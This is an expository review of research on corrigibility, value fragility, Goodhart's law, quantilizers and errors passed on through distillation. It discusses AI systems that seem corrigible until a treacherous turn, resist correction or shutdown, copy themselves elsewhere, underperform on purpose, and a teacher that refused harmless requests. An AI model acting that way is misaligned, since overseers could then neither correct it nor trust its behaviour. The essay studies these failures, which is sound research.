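One supporter of the idea compared it to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe listens for new instructions and installs them, its operators can repair almost any other fault in its software. If they accidentally install a program that doesn't listen, they can't repair that fault or any other.

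The comparison also suggests a limit to the basin, since correction can protect against many small errors but not against one that removes the willingness to accept correction. In the earlier model of copying errors, d is a copy's distance from full corrigibility. Each round corrects half of it (r = 0.5) and adds a fresh error of e = 0.1, so d settles at about 0.2. Here, unlike in the earlier model, a copy with d above 1 resists correction. If one round in a hundred adds an error of 1 instead, the average fresh error is still only 0.109, but there is an 18% chance that at least one such error occurs in 20 rounds and pushes the copy out of the basin.

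### What keeps a distilled copy in the basin

In Christiano's loop, a copy would learn to be corrigible by imitating an overseer who has learned to behave corrigibly. This works only if the overseer's behaviour is in fact corrigible and the copy acquires the disposition behind it.

Wei Dai, who has written extensively about Christiano's scheme, doubted the first of these in 2018. Translators use much of their knowledge only when they read a whole sentence, so a system that splits the sentence into small pieces may lose that knowledge. Dai suggested that a person's sense of how to be helpful and keep the user in control might work the same way. If so, the amplified system might be less corrigible than the person in it, and distillation would copy the loss. This loss would be harder to recognize than a bad translation. Another critic observed that nobody has a reliable way to measure corrigibility,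 since much of it concerns the motives behind an action.

The second requirement drew a different objection. The critic believed there was a broad basin of "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn", where a treacherous turn is a sudden betrayal once the AI is strong enough. He expected capable copies to act like maximizers of their overseer's approval, which an AI can win by being corrigible or by appearing to be. He thought things might be fine if the overseer could reliably detect bad reasoning inside the copy, but not if the overseer could check only the copy's explanations.

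An AI might also leave the basin of corrigibility without any deception. In a story that one critic admits he made up, an AI that serves one person grows fond of another. It resolves to keep helping the first person unless that person tries to hurt the second. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems minor and will probably never come up.

Yudkowsky doubts that there is a basin of attraction around corrigibility. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that corrigibility conflicts with reasoning about consequences, because an AI can't achieve most goals after somebody shuts it down. An AI that gets better at reasoning will get better at seeing this. On his view, a copy that starts out nearly corrigible will therefore become less so unless something prevents it. Christiano has to answer that the AI's reasoning serves what people currently want, including their wish to be able to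 stop it.

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) asks what it would mean for people to control an AI that can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. Such an AI could obey every order and still determine which orders it receives. Armstrong concludes that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. If he is right, developers who aim for corrigibility still have to get V close to U. Christiano replied that nobody had yet precisely defined a useful concept of corrigibility, if one exists, and that he knew of no training method that could be trusted to produce it.

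### Whether trained systems accept correction

An AI may acquire a goal before distillation or other training is finished. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid further changes, since most goals are more likely to be achieved if the AI keeps pursuing them. The AI could then resist correction of an early error in its goal.

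Hudson proposes a way to rewrite almost any goal to remove this reason to resist updates. Suppose an AI expects to earn 10 points if it keeps its present goal and 4 points, by the standard of that goal, if it accepts an update. It would give up to 6 points to prevent the update. Under the rewritten goal, the AI predicts what it would earn if it could prevent updates without giving up points, and it receives that amount even when it accepts them. It then gets 10 points either way and gains nothing by resisting. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that this doesn't sacrifice performance. The method specifies a goal that would be safe to correct, but an AI still has to learn that goal accurately enough to lose the incentive to resist.

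The behaviour of actual models is mixed. Carlsmith cites tests in which they deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, deliberately underperformed or resisted shutdown. He is somewhat reassured that their reasons appeared to be mostly familiar ones, such as finishing a task, being helpful or avoiding harm. As of late 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal.

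This is evidence against the book's account of *why* an AI would rebel, but it does little to support an argument that relies on the basin of attraction. A model that resists shutdown so that it can finish its user's task may have a nearly correct objective, but it still doesn't accept correction. A student distilled from that model could learn the same resistance if the training examples show it. If the examples contain no attempts to shut the model down, the student's response to one will depend on how it generalizes from everything else it copied.

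## Which kinds of small error are harmless under strong optimization

Several of the arguments so far depend on whether V is close enough to U, but a V that is close to U can still contain very different kinds of error. Some do little harm however hard a system optimizes V, while others can ruin the outcome even though almost every test would miss them.

### When V is close on every outcome

Jenner and Treutlein's harmless case is a V that is within a small amount e of U for every possible outcome. To see why it is harmless, let x be the best outcome by U and y the outcome with the highest V. Then:

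1. U(y) ≥ V(y) − e, because V overrates y by at most e.
2. V(y) ≥ V(x), because y has the highest V.
3. V(x) ≥ U(x) − e, because V underrates x by at most e.

Together these give U(y) ≥ U(x) − 2e. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 100 and V is never wrong by more than 1, maximizing V loses at most 2 points. The proof doesn't depend on how hard the system searches, so the limit holds for an optimizer of any power.

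The proof also needs only part of the assumption. V mustn't overrate any outcome by much, since any outcome might turn out to be y. It also mustn't underrate the best outcome by much, but it can underrate the others by any amount. An objective that is too pessimistic about strange outcomes is therefore much safer than one that is too optimistic about them.

Some large errors are harmless too. If V = 2U + 10, V gives nearly every outcome the wrong value but ranks them all correctly. But *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of U is essentially a one-bit change, and optimizing the result produces the worst possible outcome.

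The difficulty with the 2e bound is that developers can't check every outcome. They test a sample, which mostly gives them an average.

### When V is close on average

Suppose there are a million equally likely states and V equals U on all but one of them. That state is terrible (U = 0), but V gives it a score of 1, higher than any other. The average error is one millionth. Best-of-N selection will choose the terrible state whenever it is among the N states drawn, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

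| States compared (N) | Chance of choosing the terrible state |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The flaw is a thousand times rarer than in the earlier best-of-N example, so the search has to be about a thousand times larger to find it. A system that could compare all the states directly would choose the terrible one every time. No bound like 2e is possible, because the loss can be the whole value of the future even when the average error is arbitrarily small.

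A small average *squared* error, which is what developers often train a learned score to achieve, has the same weakness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a language model that proposes answers and an imperfect score that rates them. They prove that for any method of choosing an answer, there are cases where the loss is at least

¼ √(C × average squared error)

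where C is large if the best answers are ones the model rarely proposes. If the ideal answer comes up once in a million tries, C is a million. An average squared error of one in a million then allows a loss of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Not all of this loss is disaster, however. A bold method loses by choosing a rare answer that turns out to be bad, and a cautious one loses by passing over a rare answer that really was excellent.

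*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) turns the million-state example into a set of theorems. In its model, researchers test whether an agent's V is close enough to U and, if it passes, let the agent optimize the world. V counts as catastrophic if the expected U falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's power grows without limit. This must happen for every starting distribution that covers all the states and for every method of optimization that eventually concentrates on the highest values of V.

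Their simplest case has a finite number of states, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which U and V differ. If U isn't constant and no state scores 1, a catastrophic V can pass unless the test requires V to equal U everywhere. The proof uses a V that equals U except on the worst state, where V is 1. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, and people score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but scores the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches, there would be about a million settings, and the same mistake would affect only one of them.

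Values are less fragile in this setting if people consider many states perfect. Scores can't go above 1, so a terrible state can only tie with the perfect ones unless V also scores those too low. Cross and colleagues prove that, if U takes at least three different values, a catastrophic V has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 perfect states in a million, that is 1,001 errors instead of one. But this protection is partly due to their strict definition of "catastrophic". A V with a single error could still tie a terrible state with the 1,000 perfect ones, and some optimizers would choose the terrible one.

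These results treat the states as unrelated, but a real V would usually give similar outcomes similar scores. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a continuous world, where each state is a point in an n-dimensional box. A point might, for example, describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms. U and V are continuous functions that each reach 0 at some point and 1 at another. V passes the test if the chance that it differs from U by more than α on a randomly sampled state is below β. For any U, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic V passes. Roughly, the proof adds a very thin spike to V at the worst state.

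Continuity doesn't help because it puts no limit on how steep the spike can be. If neither U nor V could change by more than 10 per unit of distance along a line of length 1, the gap between them could change by at most 20 per unit. A catastrophic V has a gap of 1 at some point, so the gap would still be above 0.1 anywhere within 0.045 of that point. At least 4.5% of random samples would then reveal a disagreement. But in ten dimensions, the region where U and V must disagree can be as small as a cube with sides of 0.09, which is about one part in 29 billion of the box. The protection that smoothness gives in a simple world therefore mostly disappears in a complicated one.

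Testing only the worst state isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues note that if researchers somehow knew which state that was, testing it would ensure that V wasn't totally catastrophic, but optimizing V could still lead to an outcome almost as bad.

### When V gets the trade-offs wrong

An error that assigns a very high value only to the worst state is contrived. It is easier to imagine a system that cares about all the right things but is slightly wrong about how to trade them off against each other.

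Suppose someone divides one unit of resources between two goods, with x going to the first and 1 − x to the second. The true value is U = √(x(1 − x)), which is highest for an equal split and zero if either good is missing. Here are two proxies that both give the first good slightly too much weight:

A = x^0.55 × (1 − x)^0.45

B = 0.55x + 0.45(1 − x)

Each proxy rewards having more of either good.

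| Share for the first good (x) | U | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| 0.6 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.335 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.550 |

For fairly even splits, both proxies are within about 0.02 of U, so a test there would give little reason to prefer one over the other. Maximizing A leads to x = 0.55 and loses 0.5% of the best possible value, while maximizing B leads to x = 1 and loses all of it.

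B is dangerous because it treats the goods as substitutes, so that enough of one makes up for having none of the other. The 
size of the error in its weights isn't the cause, since even with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, maximizing B would put everything into the first good. A has the same weights as B but keeps the most important feature of U, which is that a world missing either good is worth nothing. Errors in A's weights cause little loss, and the loss shrinks quickly as the weights improve. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, maximizing A loses 2%, and halving the error to 0.55 and 0.45 cuts the loss to a quarter of that.

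*Formalizing the fragility of values* describes small changes as usually having small effects. For example, if values behave like a convex loss function (a bowl with a single lowest point), a slight change in the parameters moves the optimum only slightly.

Cross and colleagues proved a theorem about errors like B's. Their V includes every attribute that people care about, whereas the proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied leave one out. U and V are both continuous and strictly increase with each attribute, and the set of feasible combinations of attributes is bounded. A feasible combination is on the Pareto frontier if no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Optimizing some V of this kind will push U down to a given level or below if and only if U is that low somewhere on the frontier. This holds because, for any point on the frontier, we can construct an increasing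 V that has its only maximum there.

In the two-goods example, every split is on the frontier, including x = 1. (The example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because U stays at zero if one good increases while the other is absent. Adding 0.001 to U for each unit of either good would fix this. Maximizing B would then lead to an outcome worth 0.001, although the best possible outcome would be worth 0.501.) Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Some objectives that reward both would still have it serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

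The theorem also guarantees that an agent with such a V ends up on the frontier and so wastes nothing. If every point on the frontier is decent, the result is too. People could therefore make a flawed V safer by changing what is feasible. For example, if each good had to receive at least 0.2, maximizing B would lead to x = 0.8 and lose 20% instead of everything.

Optimization can drive U to its lowest feasible level only if the options include a combination that, compared with each of the others, is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one other. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural".

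### Whether training would find the bad objectives

Each of these theorems proves that a catastrophic V exists among those that pass the test. Cross and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that training is likely to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The theorems therefore show that passing such a test doesn't guarantee safety, without showing that a V that passes is usually catastrophic.

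The harm depends greatly on how the errors arise. In the million-state example, suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training replaces V's score for a random 1% of states with a random number between 0 and 1. This produces 10,000 errors instead of one. But the wrong scores are no higher on average than the right ones, so the state with the highest V has only a 1% chance of being one of the errors. If it is, its true value is 0.5 on average. Maximizing this V therefore gives an expected true value about half a percent below the maximum, and searching harder doesn't increase the risk.

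Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires knowing how often training produces each possible V. Networks seem to be biased towards simple functions, and Cross and colleagues considered using simplicity to assign the probabilities. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and the choice of language can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. A useful result would need a language in which simpler functions are the ones that real training methods produce more often.

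*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to a claim about typical outcomes. In its comparison, a robot that runs an untrained network will probably fall over and do neither good nor harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score will probably rearrange the world into something worth close to nothing. The paper defines a result as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

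They then ask how much a designer has to tell an agent about U to avoid catastrophe when the agent fully optimizes its V. Under their assumptions, V must contain at least D/p bits of information about U. D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound depends on p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so V has to be right about many alternatives.

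The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a random-score baseline of 0.001 (including an allowance for its spread) and a p of one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total because they think that specifying a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

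Their first theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Their second allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but knowing one group's value still gives no information about the others. Human values have much more structure than this. Somebody who has seen a thousand cases of cruelty can usually judge the next one, and Grace's case for optimism depends on networks being able to learn such patterns. The theorems therefore show how bad things would be if V couldn't generalize, a premise that Grace disputes.

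### How large the errors can be

If errors are random, the danger depends on how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size increases, which is called the tail of the distribution. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, the tail determines whether Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that increasing the proxy V further doesn't improve the goal U, or strong, meaning that it makes U worse.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write V as the sum of U and an error X. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. One way to model optimization is to keep only the outcomes whose V is above some threshold and then raise the threshold. If X is independent of U and has a light enough tail, and U has no upper limit, the average U of the remaining outcomes increases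 without limit. If X is heavy-tailed and U has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average U returns to its level before optimization.

For example, suppose U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error X is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, outcomes with V = 10 have an average U of 8. If X is instead usually tiny but exceeds 10 once in a million draws, an outcome with V above 10 almost certainly has a huge error and an ordinary U, because U alone exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ draws.

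"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since U only returns to its original average. How bad that average is depends on what the system is choosing from. A system choosing among the ordinary answers of a decent language model will give an ordinary answer, but the average over all possible arrangements of matter is close to worthless, as in the general argument for fragility.

Developers often train a language model to raise a learned score while penalizing it for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the score. Suppose the original model has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing an output with a score above a million. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 increases the average score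 by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The new model behaves like the original the rest of the time, so its true performance hardly changes even though its average score looks excellent.

The few learned scores they tested seem to be light-tailed. They used two reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores mostly resembled a bell curve, although the larger reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a heavy tail, because they covered a tiny fraction of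 the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

The reassuring theorems also require the error to be independent of U, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. They give an example in which U follows a standard bell curve and V is exactly right whenever U is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, V has a random error with an average of zero and a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and there is no bias at any level of U, but a very high V almost always belongs to a mediocre outcome with a lucky error. Raising the threshold can't lift the average U above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but a high V still favours the top of the mediocre range, so the limit works out at 1.)

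Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study errors that depend on U. If U and the error both follow bell curves and U varies more, the average U keeps increasing with V, even though the correlation between U and V among the selected outcomes falls to zero. A developer who saw the correlation disappear might wrongly conclude that further optimization was useless.

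The condition on how much U varies matters because, without it, selecting for V can make U worse even when no tail is heavy. For high thresholds, the average U is proportional to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of U, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the errors are large and mostly raise V for bad outcomes, and the ratio is −0.25.

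Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly where U is small. Optimization then drives U to its minimum, and does so faster if the tail of the error is lighter. A light tail is therefore not enough to make an error safe. Developers also need to know whether V tends to overrate bad outcomes in particular, and they can't measure that without some independent access to U.

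### Limiting how hard the system optimizes

If nobody can guarantee that V has the right kind of error, the alternative is to limit the optimization. Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a system called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks actions by V and chooses at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, rather than always taking the action with the highest V. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.

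Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. A quantilizer ranks actions by V, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q, and draws from those in proportion to p(a), so it chooses each of them with probability p(a)/q. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the expected harm, however one measures it, is at most 1/q times as large. In the million-state example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% chooses the terrible state with probability at most 10⁻⁶/0.01, or 0.01%. The proof assumes nothing about V, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose the errors.

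The drawback is that the same limit applies to good actions. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawing from the top 1% gives an average of about 0.995, which is close to the maximum. But if only one action in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer has at most a 0.01% chance of choosing it, while a maximizer with the right V would choose it every time. Quantilizers are therefore a poor fit for the tasks Jenner and Treutlein had in mind, where success requires something people are unlikely to try.

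Best-of-N selection has a similar limit when N is small, because it makes any action at most N times as likely as before. The best of 100 therefore has the same maximum risk of 0.01%, but its value averages 0.990 instead of 0.995 in the evenly spread example. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy under this kind of limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sometimes observes a false reward. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero if only a small fraction of states have false rewards. Some other ways of adding randomness, such as a soft-max rule, don't give comparable guarantees. Soft-max makes a state exponentially more likely as its observed reward increases, so a single false reward that is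 higher than all the others can receive most of the probability.

Quantilizers have known weaknesses. If a quantilizer draws from the top 1% three times in a row, a particular sequence of three actions, including one that leads to disaster, can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as it was under the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also do badly if ordinary actions often have extremely good or extremely bad consequences. And if the base distribution already has a 1% chance of disaster, a limit of 100 times that chance still allows disaster to be certain.

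A better V can make it safe to optimize harder. Suppose U and V have a positive correlation r over the base distribution, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. V is then equal to rU + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is the part of V that has nothing to do with U, in the sense that the two are uncorrelated. Moving away from the base distribution can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new distribution is from the base. Therefore

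gain in U ≥ (gain in V − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table shows the guaranteed gain in U, in standard deviations, if V follows a bell curve.

| Drawing from | Gain in V | Guaranteed gain in U if r = 0.99 | Guaranteed gain in U if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.27 | none |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | none | none |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can be safe to use for mild selection, but under strong selection even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that U improves. U may still improve where the table entry is "none", but the correlation alone can't ensure it.

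*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that training on the penalized proxy also improves the true reward for agents that act over time, if the penalty compares how often the new and original policies reach each situation and take each action there. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength should be the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a less accurate proxy needs a stronger penalty.

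Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to choose among a language model's answers. They prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N increases. They also prove that their method avoids this, even with unlimited samples, and achieves the best possible guarantee for a score of a given accuracy. Marklund and colleagues prove a positive result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then however few bits of information a designer can supply about U, optimizing some proxy by the right amount does better than an uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't specify that amount.

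All these guarantees compare the result with a base distribution or an original policy, so they are only as good as that starting point. A student that imitates people could serve as the starting point, but its own errors would then be part of the base. If the student is ten times as likely as its teacher to take some harmful action, a quantilizer that draws from the student's top 1% could be a thousand times as likely as the teacher to take it.

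## What errors distillation makes

Experiments give some evidence of whether a student's errors are random, concentrated in rare cases, or biased towards the same wrong outcomes. Researchers can't read a student's V directly from its network, so they study its outputs and choices.

### How closely students match their teachers

A student can do its task well without closely copying its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished task performance from fidelity to the teacher in image classifiers. They measured fidelity mainly as the share of test images on which student and teacher give the same top answer.

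On handwritten digits, a small network copied a teacher of the same design almost perfectly, with over 99% agreement. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the teacher and student also had the same design, so a perfect copy was possible, but they agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images even with the largest set of training examples. With few examples, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding examples made it match the teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy.

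When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. Even that figure overstates how much the student copied, because a network with 75% accuracy and another with 95% must agree on at least 70% of images even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

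"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" traces students' failure to match their teachers mainly to training. In one experiment, a student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it trained on after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. When the student instead started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights, agreement jumped to nearly 100% once the teacher's share reached 37.5%. The student was therefore able to represent a perfect copy of the teacher, but ordinary training from random weights couldn't find it.

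Later work has found the same gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity was always below 100%, although students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation when data was scarce. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares whole responses instead of single tokens and argues that distillation adds systematic distortions regardless of the teacher's strengths.

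These disagreements are much larger than the tiny gap between V and U in most versions of the fragility argument, but most of them could still be harmless. In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, the teachers were right about only 71% of the test images, so a student could often disagree with them just by making different mistakes on hard images. Still, the studies do undermine the inference that a student that scores as well as its teacher must have acquired its teacher's judgement.

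### Losses in rare cases

The best-known evidence that errors gather in particular places comes from two other ways of shrinking a network: pruning, which deletes some of its weights, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks per setting on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did.

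| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| Half the weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% of the weights pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| Quantized to 8-bit whole numbers | 76.5% | 119 |

Pruning half the weights reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but unevenly across classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, though the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

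Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images whose most common predicted label changed after compression. Removing 90% of the weights changed it for about 10% of the test images. The uncompressed networks were already only about 40% accurate on these images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also found that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, so preserving the original predictions for some of them had little value.

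Requests that a chat model should refuse are a rare case of this kind, and several recent studies have tested whether distillation preserves refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student was trained on answers from the medical model Meditron-7B. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the teacher failed to refuse 14% of the time and the student 94%, compared with 78% for the student's base model before distillation. However, the teacher was a questionable example of safety, because an automatic classifier flagged 66% of its responses as unsafe.

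Distillation can make a safe student less safe. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families had already learned to refuse harmful requests, but distillation on harmless tasks made them more willing to comply, as well as more useful. The format of the training prompts made this loss of safety worse. *DART* (2026) describes a similar loss in a student trained to judge when people from different groups should be treated differently. The student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. Further rounds of auditing and repair left the model more accurate and less toxic than it was originally.

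The likely explanation is that examples of ordinary tasks contain few refusals or none, much as a gap in its examples made Hinton's digit reader misread threes. This is an error of omission rather than a new wish to do harm, and it suggests that developers should include refusals in what they distil. A student may then even be better than its teacher. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming overcautious.

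### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Missing examples can't explain everything that students learn. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
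2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. They train a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it becomes more likely to answer "cat".

The same thing can happen with more worrying traits. Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher, and the students became misaligned too.

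Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. A simplified version of their argument shows why the subject of the data need not matter. Suppose the student starts from the parameters θ that the teacher had before it acquired the trait, and the teacher now has θ + d, where d is a small change. On any input, changing the parameters slightly changes the outputs by about J times that change, where J is a matrix that depends on the input and on θ. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

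s = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

s · d = η|Jd|²

which is never negative. On every input, cat-related or not, the student's step has some component in the teacher's direction or none at all, but never one in the opposite direction. If d came from a training step that strengthened a love of cats, s will tend to strengthen it as well. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer applies to it, and Cloud and colleagues failed to get transfer between independently initialized models.

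This seems to conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that starting a student from its teacher's *initial* weights made no difference to fidelity. But their networks trained for a long time and moved far from where they began. In most experiments on subliminal learning, teacher and student are slight modifications of the same fully trained language model, so they remain close. They are more like the student that started near its teacher's finished weights and became an almost perfect copy.

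Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on context. A student trained with a particular opening instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with that instruction, but in about 13% without it.

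In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models that differed in their initial weights, training data, size or architecture, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, but it helps a great deal with number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

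The difference between same-model and cross-model pairs was less consistent when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. In this setup, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 cross-model pairs. Most of the detailed experiments used very small models, and the strongest cross-model results with numbers often came after so much training that the students' general language ability declined.

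A preference for an animal is also very different from a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments don't distinguish between a student that has acquired its teacher's preference for owls and one that has only become more likely to mention owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can shift more towards a related trait than towards its teacher's own. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald might produce a student that mostly favours another colour. If values transfer in this way, the student could end up with a consistent aim that is similar to its teacher's but not the same, which is the kind of error the fragility argument is about. So far, the evidence for this kind of error concerns traits such as favourite colours.

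### Dispositions towards harm

Some recent experiments use dispositions that matter more for safety. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations, then trained students of the same model family on its answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts. They tested everything on 100 harmful requests. With Qwen2.5, a teacher that complied with 92% of the requests produced a student that complied with 60%. A student of the unaltered teacher complied with 6%, and that teacher with 4%, so the share of the fault that passed to the student was

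(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 61%

Llama-2 was more resistant. Its student complied with only 5% of requests when the teacher complied with 45%, but with 25% when the teacher complied with 94%.

If each round of distillation passed on 61% of an inherited fault, and each student started from a sound model, about 8% of the fault would remain after five rounds. Llama-2's threshold suggests that small faults could fade even faster. But a developer who kept training the same model would not start from a sound one each time, and König and colleagues leave open whether repeated distillation makes the problem worse.

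In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a choice closer to a conflict of values. They trained two versions of the model Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to risk harming people for the sake of its task and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions and the unaltered model then answered ordinary reasoning and science questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version had answered correctly, and trained students with different base models on them. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option in new scenarios that required a choice between an operational goal and people's safety.

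| | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own choices | 25% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28% | 45% | 52% |

The students' choices closely followed their teachers', although none of the training answers concerned safety. Inspecting those answers would not have revealed the difference. Testing the students' ability would not have revealed it either, because students of both altered teachers did about equally well on new questions.

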